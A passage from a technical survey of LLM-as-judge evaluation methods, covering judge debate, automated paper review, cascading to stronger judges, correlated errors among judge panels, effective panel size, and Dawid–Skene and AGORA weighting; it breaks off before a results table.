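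Judging alone, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict in both orders for 82% of MT-Bench pairs. After one round of debate with a copy of itself, this fell to 72%, and two more rounds didn't bring it back up. Consistency fell in every pairing of models. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but some of the drop may be ordinary instability, because a critic told to disagree can also overturn a verdict at random. The test also doesn't measure accuracy.

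### An area chair for full papers

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine learning papers and includes an automated reviewer for texts as long as a conference paper. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five independent reviews of a paper, each with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a recommendation to accept or reject. The same model then makes the final decision in the role of area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference.

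The latest validation compares these decisions with those of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The human figures come from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2021, where two committees independently reviewed the same papers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

| | o4-mini, papers from 2017–2024 | o4-mini, papers from 2025 | Human committees |
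|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 17% | 17% | 52% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 45% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because they appeared after o4-mini's training cutoff. On these, the model matched the human committees in balanced accuracy but made the opposite errors. Human committees rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while o4-mini accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected. Overall, o4-mini accepted about two thirds of the 2025 papers in the sample, whereas the conference had accepted 44%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

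An area chair that reads five reviews written by the same model can reduce noise between runs, but it probably shares the reviewers' leniency. The article shows that the whole procedure works about as well as a human committee by one measure. It doesn't show whether the area chair contributes to that result, because it doesn't compare the area chair's decisions with the average of the five scores or with a single review.

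### Calling the stronger judge only when the first is unsure

A stronger model can also replace a doubtful rating without reading it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible answer, but no text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra.

JEV judges every item first. If the probability of its verdict reaches a threshold, the verdict is final. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the item independently, without seeing JEV's verdict, and its answer is final. With a threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, the results on 1,610 pairs of answers were:

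| Dataset | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Share sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |

The combination beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two models made different errors and JEV's confidence was usually low when it was wrong. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out a solution, JEV's confidence was low much more often and the saving was smaller.

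The evaluator needs labelled items to set the threshold. Li, Miao and colleagues look for the lowest threshold that loses at most two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. With only 100 labels, the measured loss is unreliable. On one new dataset, a threshold of 0.9 lost two points, and the differences on single items had a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a cautious estimate of the loss is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.14/√100, or 4.3 points. The researchers therefore required the cautious estimate to stay within two points, which raised the threshold to 0.95. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new datasets, this rule sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy of 90.2% at about three quarters of the cost.

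The method fails when the first judge is confidently wrong. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 checked 200 longer answers for made-up content, with no source to compare them against. They were right only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have helped. Essays and many reports are more like these answers than like the pairs in the table.

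Errors that both judges make also go uncorrected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models on rubric criteria. Li, Miao and colleagues report that in this comparison the other models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, and that combining them with JEV saved money but barely improved on the best single judge.

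*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) extends the idea to whole panels, adding a judge only when its expected contribution justifies the cost of the call. That contribution depends on which judges have already rated the text, so a reliable judge may add nothing to a panel that already contains a similar one. A judge that is unreliable overall may still be useful for one kind of text.

Disagreement among the panel's judges can serve as the sign of doubt. In the worked example, the stronger model would answer only questions 2, 3 and 5, on which the judges split. This saves little on long texts because most of the cost comes from reading the report, so answering one question costs almost as much as answering all of them. If a report has 20 questions and each independently has a 10% chance of being doubtful, 88% of reports will have at least one doubtful question. The stronger model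 would then have to read nearly nine reports in ten to answer a tenth of the questions. Sending it only the section relevant to the disputed question would reduce the cost, if the question can be answered from that section alone.

### Reasons against counts

The best argument for an aggregator is that errors in a long text can be hard to find but easy to confirm. If only one of three judges notices that a figure on page 3 contradicts one on page 17, the other two outvote it, but an aggregator that receives both quotations only needs to compare them. The argument is weaker for dimensions such as style, where a quotation rarely shows which judge is right.

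However, the bias of a single model affects every final rating. In the example from the previous section, the judges' shared bias is 0.5 and their own biases and noise each have a variance of 1, so the average of three judges has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 0.92. An aggregator that relies entirely on its own reading does better only if its own bias and noise have a combined variance below 0.67, a third of an ordinary judge's. A much stronger model may achieve this, but the evaluator has to check.

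An aggregator may also just follow the majority. Ma and colleagues told single judges that most people preferred one of two answers, and between 22% and 31% of the verdicts changed, although some of these changes were probably noise. Aggregators that selected or formed a verdict from several judges' ratings were about as easily swayed as single judges. The researchers didn't vary how the judges themselves voted, which would be the more relevant test for a panel. An evaluator can reduce the risk by listing each distinct reason once for the aggregator, without saying how many judges gave it.

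It is also uncertain whether an aggregator can recognise the better judge. Ma and colleagues added a judge modified to remove its position bias. The aggregators did not select its verdicts more often than the other judges', and their own position bias hardly decreased. However, the modified judge was an old model and may have been less accurate in other ways.

Finally, nobody can inspect how an aggregator weighs the ratings, whereas anyone can recalculate an average. The aggregator's explanation may not describe what determined its answer, and a new version of the model may weigh the same ratings differently.

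### A fair comparison

A stronger model that combines the judges' ratings should beat both their average and its own rating of the text without them, at the same cost. If it is compared only with the average, any improvement may come entirely from the stronger model's own reading. The best single judge can also be hard to beat. On MNLI, a set of short language-inference questions, Kohli found that nine judges voting were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best of them alone.

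Suppose the stronger model costs five times as much per input token as an ordinary judge, and the three judges' answers and reasons come to 600 tokens. With a report of 9,000 tokens, and ignoring the cost of output, the options cost as follows, in units of one ordinary input token:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Average of three judges | 27,000 |
| Three judges, aggregator reads only their answers and reasons | 30,000 |
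| Stronger model alone | 45,000 |
| Average of eight judges | 72,000 |
| Three judges, aggregator also reads the report | 75,000 |

An aggregator that reads the report should therefore be compared with an average of eight judges rather than three. An aggregator that reads only the answers and reasons costs much less to run than the stronger model alone, so it could be worthwhile even if slightly less accurate.

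None of these studies made the full comparison:

| Study | Compared with an average or vote | Compared with the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kartáč and colleagues | No, the supervisor gives no score | No |
| Li, Mohamud and colleagues | Yes, the summarising model did worse than a vote | No |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Yes, but only for consistency |
| Lu and colleagues | No | No |
| Li, Miao and colleagues | No | Yes, with similar accuracy at lower cost |

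Only Lu and colleagues used full-length papers, and they made neither comparison. For long reports, the safer choice for now is to divide the work as OpeNLGauge does, using the average of the judges' ratings as the score and having a stronger model merge their reasons into a list for the writer. The evaluator can also ask the stronger model for its own rating and save it. Once some of the reports have human ratings, the evaluator can check which of the two scores is closer to them.

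## How independent the judges' errors are

A panel is more accurate than its individual judges only if those judges make different mistakes. In the earlier comparison of nine ratings, nine different judges did best because the example assumed that their biases were independent. Researchers have tested this assumption on short texts and found that it holds poorly.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

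Judges' scores should be correlated, because good judges will all rate an excellent report higher than a poor one. A judge's error is its score minus the correct score, and correlation weakens a panel only when it is between these errors.

The correlation between two judges' scores can be very different from the correlation between their errors. Suppose the quality of a set of reports has a standard deviation of 2 points, and each judge adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the judges' scores is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, although their errors are uncorrelated. But if the reports were all equally good, a correlation of 0.8 between the scores would come entirely from shared errors. Both cases produce the same agreement between judges, so measuring the correlation between their errors requires human reference scores.

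Judges can also agree well with people and still make the same mistakes as each other. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which uses short answers to riddles, individual judges agreed with human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other, with a kappa of around 0.8, but the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. One shared mistake was rejecting valid answers that differed from the expected one. Individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of these, compared with about 5% of the answers people had labelled simply correct.

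### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number k of voters, the majority is right with probability

P(k) = Σ C(k,m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ, summed over m from (k + 1)/2 to k,

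where C(k,m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of k. If p is above 1/2, P(k) rises with every two voters added and approaches 1. With p = 0.7, it is 0.78 for three voters, 0.90 for nine and 0.98 for 25. If p is below 1/2, P(k) falls towards 0, and a single voter does better than any larger group.

Language model judges can violate both conditions. A judge that is right on 70% of questions may get nearly all the easy ones right but most of the misleading ones wrong. Voting lowers accuracy on the misleading questions.

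Judges' errors are independent if, once the correct answer is known, one judge's vote gives no information about another's. Models trained on similar data probably don't meet this condition. If one judge misses a contradiction because the conflicting passages are far apart, another judge will probably miss it too.

### The effective number of judges

Let the errors of k judges each have variance s², and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, which average rs²:

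Var(sum) = ks² + k(k − 1)rs².

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

With r = 0, this is the familiar s²/k. With r = 1, it is s², and the extra judges add nothing. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose mean would have the same variance:

k_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli takes this formula from survey statistics and measures an average error correlation of r = 0.391 for nine judges, so k_eff = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. If r stays the same, adding judges cannot raise k_eff above 1/r, which is 2.56 here.

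| Error correlation r | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

For yes/no answers, a judge's error is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 items. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9 items. If they are both wrong on 17, the correlation between their errors is (0.17 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.38.

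The effective number of judges does not measure a constant bias that all the judges share. If every judge rates every report one point too high and their remaining errors are independent, r is 0 and k_eff equals k.

Noise can also make a panel look better by this measure. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance 0.4 and an independent part with variance 0.6. The error correlation r is then 0.4, and for nine judges k_eff is 2.1 and the variance of the mean error is 0.47. If independent noise with variance 1 is added to every judge, r drops to 0.2 and k_eff rises to 3.5, but the variance of the mean error also rises, to 0.58. Low error correlation alone is therefore not a good enough reason to choose a set of judges.

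### Fifteen answers from three judges

In the worked example, three judges each answered five questions about a report's coherence. The 15 answers are not independent, for two reasons. An ambiguous passage can lead all three judges to answer the same question wrongly. Also, a judge that forms a good overall impression of a report may answer yes too readily to all five questions, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) includes the halo effect in its audit of language models that score essays.

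The formula works for answers as well as judges, with r averaged over all pairs of answers. Fifteen answers form 105 pairs. The correlations in this table are invented for illustration:

| Pair of answers | Number of pairs | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, different questions | 30 | 0.3 |
| Different judges, same question | 15 | 0.4 |
| Different judges, different questions | 60 | 0.1 |

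The average correlation is (30 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.1)/105 = 0.2, so the 15 answers are equivalent to 15/(1 + 14 × 0.2), or about four, independent answers. With the same correlations, three judges could never provide the equivalent of more than six independent answers, no matter how many questions they answered. Unlimited judges answering the same five questions could provide only slightly more than six.

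Treating the 15 answers as independent would therefore make the standard error too small by a factor of nearly two. Asking each question in a separate call might reduce the correlation between one judge's answers, but different judges could still misread the same passage.

### Nine judges on three datasets

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads a premise and a hypothesis, usually about a sentence each, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations.

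Each dataset had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and a judge counted as right if it matched the most common label. Kohli also simulated a panel in which each judge kept its own error rate but voted independently of the others. A further test used answer pairs from RewardBench.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
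| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. Combining their votes raised accuracy by 4.5 points, but it would have added more than 26 if their errors had been independent. On the other three datasets, the best single judge did clearly better than the panel, although an evaluator needs human labels to know which judge that is.

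The 94% prediction for MNLI is higher than the 87% that Condorcet's formula gives for nine judges with an accuracy of 67.5%, because MNLI has three labels. Wrong votes split between the two incorrect labels, so the correct label can win with only four votes.

The judges' errors were concentrated on the same items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In half of these 51 cases, the judges mostly saw a contradiction where people had not.

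Some of these mistakes are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 were among the third on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity explains only a small part of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Items that are easy for people may still be hard for all language models, but errors shared for that reason limit a panel just as much.

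Kohli also estimates an effective number of votes for people by drawing ten of the 100 labels for each item at random, so the labels don't come from the same ten people throughout. The effective number was 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice the judges' number. Although the draws are independent for any given item, the effective number is far below ten because many of the labels differ from the majority at once on an ambiguous item. A realistic target for nine judges on these texts is therefore perhaps five effective votes.

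On MNLI, the effective number of judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when the prompt or the temperature changed. Having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes helped little. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on other items raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without human labels, lowered it to 70.7%. This method did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. Weights based on the error correlations closed a fifth of that gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. No set of weights can recover the right answer when all nine judges give the same wrong one.

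### Different developers, similar mistakes

Evaluators usually try to diversify a panel by choosing models from different developers. In Kohli's panel, this made little difference on MNLI. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven developers had an effective number of 1.93, less than the full panel's 2.18.

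Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had already found the same pattern outside judging in a much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered incorrectly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. For 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

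Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Choosing the strongest model from each developer can therefore produce a panel of judges that make very similar errors. In an extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

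Shared errors also favour some of the models being judged over others. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, weaker models got too much credit, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same developer as the grading model. Anyone using a panel to evaluate reports by several AI systems should therefore leave out judges from the same model families as those systems, or at least check how the results change without them.

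### Why the number depends on the target

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurements with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They used the same three language-inference datasets, again with 1,000 items each, and calculated three different effective sizes:

| Target | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
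| Matching the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Matching the distribution of human labels | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.45 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations from people | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The top row uses the same formula as the nine-judge study. The newer panel had more than three times as many judges, but its effective number of judges was slightly lower on all three datasets. Solving the formula for the average error correlation gives 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine older models. The newer panel has more models per developer, which may explain part of the increase, but the increase also fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models share more errors.

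The middle row is for an evaluator who wants to know how opinions are divided. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a panel that votes unanimously for the first label is right about the majority but wrong about the distribution. Li, Yu and Li measured this by calculating the squared error between the panel's vote shares and the human shares. On MNLI, one randomly drawn human label per item has an expected squared error of 0.454, and m labels have 0.454/m. The panel's error was 0.197, which matches the expected error of 0.454/0.197, or 2.3, human labels per item. If the judges' average variance and covariance stayed the same, an unlimited number of judges would raise this to only 2.4.

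The bottom row measures how many different ways the judges deviate from people, but not how large those deviations are. Li, Yu and Li construct a small panel where increasing this variety by 14% also increases the squared error by 25%. The bottom row is therefore the least useful of the three figures for deciding how much to trust a panel score, even though it makes the panel look best.

The goal can also be to rank the systems that wrote the texts. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that yes/no scores can give the correct ranking even if the judges' errors are correlated. Suppose a judge says yes to 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones, whichever system wrote them. A system whose texts are good half the time gets 60% yes answers, and one whose texts are good 60% of the time gets 66%. With enough texts, this judge alone ranks the two correctly. The proof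 doesn't extend to scales with three or more levels, and it requires the judge to treat all systems alike. A judge that is more lenient towards models from its own developer violates that condition.

### Choosing members that complement each other

Li, Yu and Li compared the panel of the most accurate judges with every other panel of the same size that could be formed from their 32 models. They did this for panels of five and of seven, on the three inference datasets and on a set of 1,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. In all eight cases, some panels had both higher accuracy and more varied errors than the panel of the most accurate judges.

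Replacing at most two members was enough to find such a panel. When the researchers looked for the greatest variety among panels with higher accuracy, variety rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. When they looked for the highest accuracy, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points. In the search for variety, the removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A strong judge that repeats the other members' mistakes can therefore help a panel less than a weaker judge that makes different ones.

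These gains are inflated because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items. They compared 3,645 candidate panels of five and 6,475 of seven, so some would look better by luck. On 1,000 items, a gain of 0.1 percentage points is a single item. An evaluator with 50 rated reports should compare only a few panels and test the best one on reports not used to choose it.

Kohli's results also suggest that removing a judge can help. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and dropping any one of five other judges also raised it. Most of these gains were under a point, so they may not hold on other items.

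### What a unanimous verdict is worth

If nine independent judges with an accuracy of about 68% all gave the same answer, Kohli estimates that it would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. The nine actual judges agreed unanimously on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290 (90.9%). On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign that an answer is reliable, but the judges' unanimous answers were wrong hundreds of times more often than expected if their errors were independent.

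Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied the most dangerous case, in which every judge accepts a false statement. They took short factual claims that were true and changed a number or a name in each. Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, then had to accept or reject each claim without a source. To exclude claims that were simply too hard, the researchers counted unanimous mistakes only among the false claims that GPT-4o had detected:

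| Change to the claim | False claims | Accepted by all three judges | Expected with independent errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 214 | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Name | 286 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 18.1 |

The rarer mistake has the higher ratio. A third kind of change had a ratio of 54.6, but this came from a single claim out of 296. An evaluator should therefore look first at how often all the judges are wrong together, and then at how that compares with the rate expected if their errors were independent.

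These results also show that calling a stronger judge only when the panel disagrees misses the errors all the judges share. In a test with all the altered numbers, the panel's majority accepted 43% of the false claims. Checking only the disputed claims against a trusted source reduced this to 20%, all of them claims that every judge had accepted. When the judges had a source for every claim the majority had accepted, they accepted none of the false ones.

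Giving judges a source helps only with errors that the source can reveal. When the false claims contradicted themselves, judges with a source accepted 14% of them, while the majority of judges without one accepted only about 1%. Extra documents may therefore not help judges find contradictions within a report, and could even distract them.

Larger models did not solve the problem. When given 190 false scientific claims without a source, the panel of smaller models unanimously accepted 10, and a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 21.

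Unanimity is even weaker evidence that a verdict is right when the criterion is a matter of taste. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, o3 and GPT-5.4 to judge analogies and invented concepts, for example whether a concept was coherent. One of the researchers made 150 judgements on 60 items without seeing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with the panel's majority 66% of the time overall and 75% of the time when the panel was unanimous. On the 54 judgements where the panel was split, they must therefore have agreed about 50% of the time. These figures depend on one person's ratings, and the 75% figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

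An evaluator can measure directly how often unanimous answers are wrong by having people check a random sample of them. If about 9% are wrong, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The evaluator should sample unanimous "yes" and "no" answers separately, because a panel of severe judges may be reliable only when it says yes.

### From short texts to long reports

The nine-judge and 32-judge studies used short texts with a fixed set of labels, and Zhou and Lin limit their conclusions to short factual claims, so an error correlation of 0.39 may not hold for research reports. The correlation could be higher for long texts, because judges tend to miss errors in the same places and may all overrate the same rich-looking prose. It could also be lower, because a long report contains more for judges to notice and disagree about.

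The résumé test by Kim and colleagues is closer to document evaluation. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and the researchers compared 450 of these ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent judges.

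This figure is probably too high, because part of the correlation can come from errors in the human rating. If a person rates a résumé too low, every model that rates it correctly appears to rate it too high. Suppose nine judges make independent errors with variance 1, and the human rating has an independent error with the same variance. The measured error correlation is then 0.5, and the nine judges appear to be worth 1.8 independent judges. If the reference is instead the average of three such human ratings with independent errors, the correlation falls to 0.25 and the nine judges appear to be worth 3.

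Li, Yu and Li saw a similar effect when they used five human labels per item instead of 100. Their measure of variety fell from 4.24 to 3.35 on MNLI and from 6.46 to 4.36 on SNLI, although the judges' answers had not changed. Long reports rarely have more than a few human ratings each, so the problem is likely to be serious for them.

With two human ratings per report, an evaluator can remove this effect by comparing each judge with a different person. Let R1 and R2 be the two people's ratings. If their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, then

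- the covariance between the errors of judges A and B is the covariance of A − R1 with B − R2;
- the variance of A's own error is the covariance of A − R1 with A − R2.

The error correlation is the covariance of the two judges' errors divided by the square root of the product of their error variances. The method fails if the two people share a bias that varies from report to report, such as a preference for long reports.

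In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilized with about 200 to 300 items, and noisier human ratings would need more. The 640 research reports in LongJudgeBench that two annotators rated might be enough for a first estimate on long texts.

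## Weighting judges without human ratings

A plain mean gives every judge the same weight, so unreliable judges dilute the ratings of reliable ones. Judges also share biases, which stay in the mean however many judges the evaluator adds. Human ratings would help with both problems, but long texts rarely have many. Several methods are therefore designed to estimate the right weight for each judge from the judges' ratings alone.

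### How much judges differ and what biases they share

In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) had ten models rate short texts and compared each model's ratings with human ratings. Spearman's correlation ranged from 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.70 for Gemma 4 31B on Topical-Chat's conversation replies, and from 0.40 to 0.57 on SummEval's summaries. Gemma, an open model, did better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both datasets, which few evaluators would have guessed.

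Formatting and references can shift a whole panel's scores. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) compared original answers with GPT-4 rewrites that added either bold type and emojis or a reference. On a scale from 1 to 10, the panel's mean score changed by an average of 0.51 points for the formatting and 0.33 for the reference. These are absolute changes, so they include noise, and some rewrites also rephrased or expanded the answer.

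In a more extreme test, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the correct answer to a question and a deliberately wrong response that used a phrase such as "Thought process:" to look like a solution. A majority of the panel accepted the wrong response 67% of the time when the phrase was "Thought process:" and 56% of the time when it was "Solution".

Two other biases matter for long reports. Judges can reward surface coverage, as Qwen3-Max did with the chemistry answer, and they can favour models from their own family. However, the extra credit that Kim and colleagues measured came from shared wrong answers, so it is only indirect evidence that judges prefer their own family's writing.

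### Dawid–Skene

A. P. Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for weighting raters without known answers in 1979. For a yes/no question, it assumes that every report has a hidden true answer. Each judge j has a table of error rates with two unknown numbers:

- a(j), the probability that the judge answers yes when the true answer is yes;
- b(j), the probability that the judge answers no when the true answer is no.

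The share π of reports whose true answer is yes is also unknown. The method estimates all these numbers by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between calculating the error rates from the current probabilities of the true answers and recalculating those probabilities from the error rates. It repeats these steps until the numbers barely change.

The second step assumes that the judges err independently (conditional independence), as Condorcet's theorem does. The odds that the true answer is yes are then π/(1 − π) multiplied by one factor for each judge. The factor is a(j)/(1 − b(j)) if judge j answered yes and (1 − a(j))/b(j) if judge j answered no.

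Suppose judges A, B and C answer question 3 of the worked example, about the consistent use of key terms, for 12 reports. The method can start by using the share of yes votes as the probability that the true answer is yes:

| A | B | C | Reports | Starting probability of yes | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
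| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.02 |

The expected number of true yes answers is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, so π is 1/2. Judge B said yes to the reports in the top two rows, which contain five of those six, so a(B) = 5/6. Judge A said yes to the reports in the first and third rows, which contain four of the six, so a(A) = 2/3. The table is symmetrical, so b(B) is also 5/6 and b(A) is also 2/3. Judge C always answers as B does, so it has the same error rates.

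The report in the worked example belongs in the second row, because A answered no and the others yes. Its new odds are

1 × (1/3)/(2/3) × (5/6)/(1/6) × (5/6)/(1/6) = 1/2 × 5 × 5 = 12.5,

which is a probability of 0.93. In the next round, A's two rates fall to 0.53 and those of B and C rise to 0.95. After enough rounds, A's rates approach 0.5, the same as a coin flip, and its answers no longer count.

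The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote, in which judge j's weight is

w(j) = log [a(j)b(j) / ((1 − a(j))(1 − b(j)))].

After the first round, B has a weight of 3.2 and A has 1.4. According to *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), weights based on the log-odds of accuracy are optimal if the voters are conditionally independent.

In the earlier example, though, A correctly found that the report defined unemployment in two ways. If B and C both tend to miss changes of definition, they agree because they make the same mistake, and Dawid–Skene gives them more weight for agreeing.

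The method also requires the assumption that the judges are right more often than wrong, because swapping the hidden "yes" and "no" labels and adjusting every error rate to match would fit the 12 reports equally well. The starting probabilities determine which of these two solutions the method reaches.

Results with Dawid–Skene vary widely between datasets. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a majority vote on six collections of online comments and pairs of answers. Dawid–Skene was more accurate on three, by up to 10.5 percentage points, and less accurate on the other three, by up to 15. In the nine-judge study, it was slightly less accurate on one dataset and slightly more accurate on another.

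### AGORA: graded ratings and linked dimensions

Dawid–Skene needs much more data when judges use a graded scale. With K levels, each judge's table has K(K − 1) unknown numbers, or 20 on a scale from 1 to 5. The method also ignores the order of the levels. Ahn reduces the unknown numbers to K per judge with the graded-response model, which psychologists developed for scoring tests.

In AGORA, each report has a hidden quality θ on each dimension, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability that judge j gives a rating of at least k is

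P(rating ≥ k) = σ(α(j)θ − β(j,k)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The reliability α(j) determines how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality. The thresholds β(j,k) describe how the judge uses the scale, and a severe judge has high ones. A scale with K levels has K − 1 thresholds.

A yes/no question has a single threshold, so each judge has two parameters:

P(yes) = σ(α(j)θ − β(j)).

For example, a judge with α = 2 and β = 1 answers yes for 27% of average reports and 73% of reports that are one standard deviation better. A judge with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 answers yes for 48% and 52%, so its answers carry almost no information about quality. In AGORA's final score, a judge's weight is roughly proportional to α² times a factor that depends on the report. For a yes/no question, that factor is largest when the judge is equally likely to answer yes or no. An answer from a judge that says yes to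 nearly every report of similar quality therefore gets little weight.

For yes/no questions, Dawid–Skene also has two parameters per judge, so AGORA has no advantage in parameter count. Ahn proves that if the hidden quality also has only two levels, the two methods need the same number of reports to reach the same accuracy. In one theoretical example with five levels, Dawid–Skene needed about 12 times as many reports as AGORA.

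AGORA can still improve its ratings by estimating how strongly the hidden qualities are correlated. If incoherent summaries also tend to be less relevant, for instance, the coherence ratings help to estimate relevance. This is useful when there are few reports, but it assumes that a judge's errors on different dimensions are independent. A halo effect breaks this assumption, and the correlated errors can then be counted as a real link between the qualities.

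Ahn formed 100 random panels of five judges from the ten models and compared the combined scores with human ratings. The third benchmark, WMT22, consists of translations from English into German. Each number is an average Spearman correlation, first for samples of 50 texts and then for the full set:

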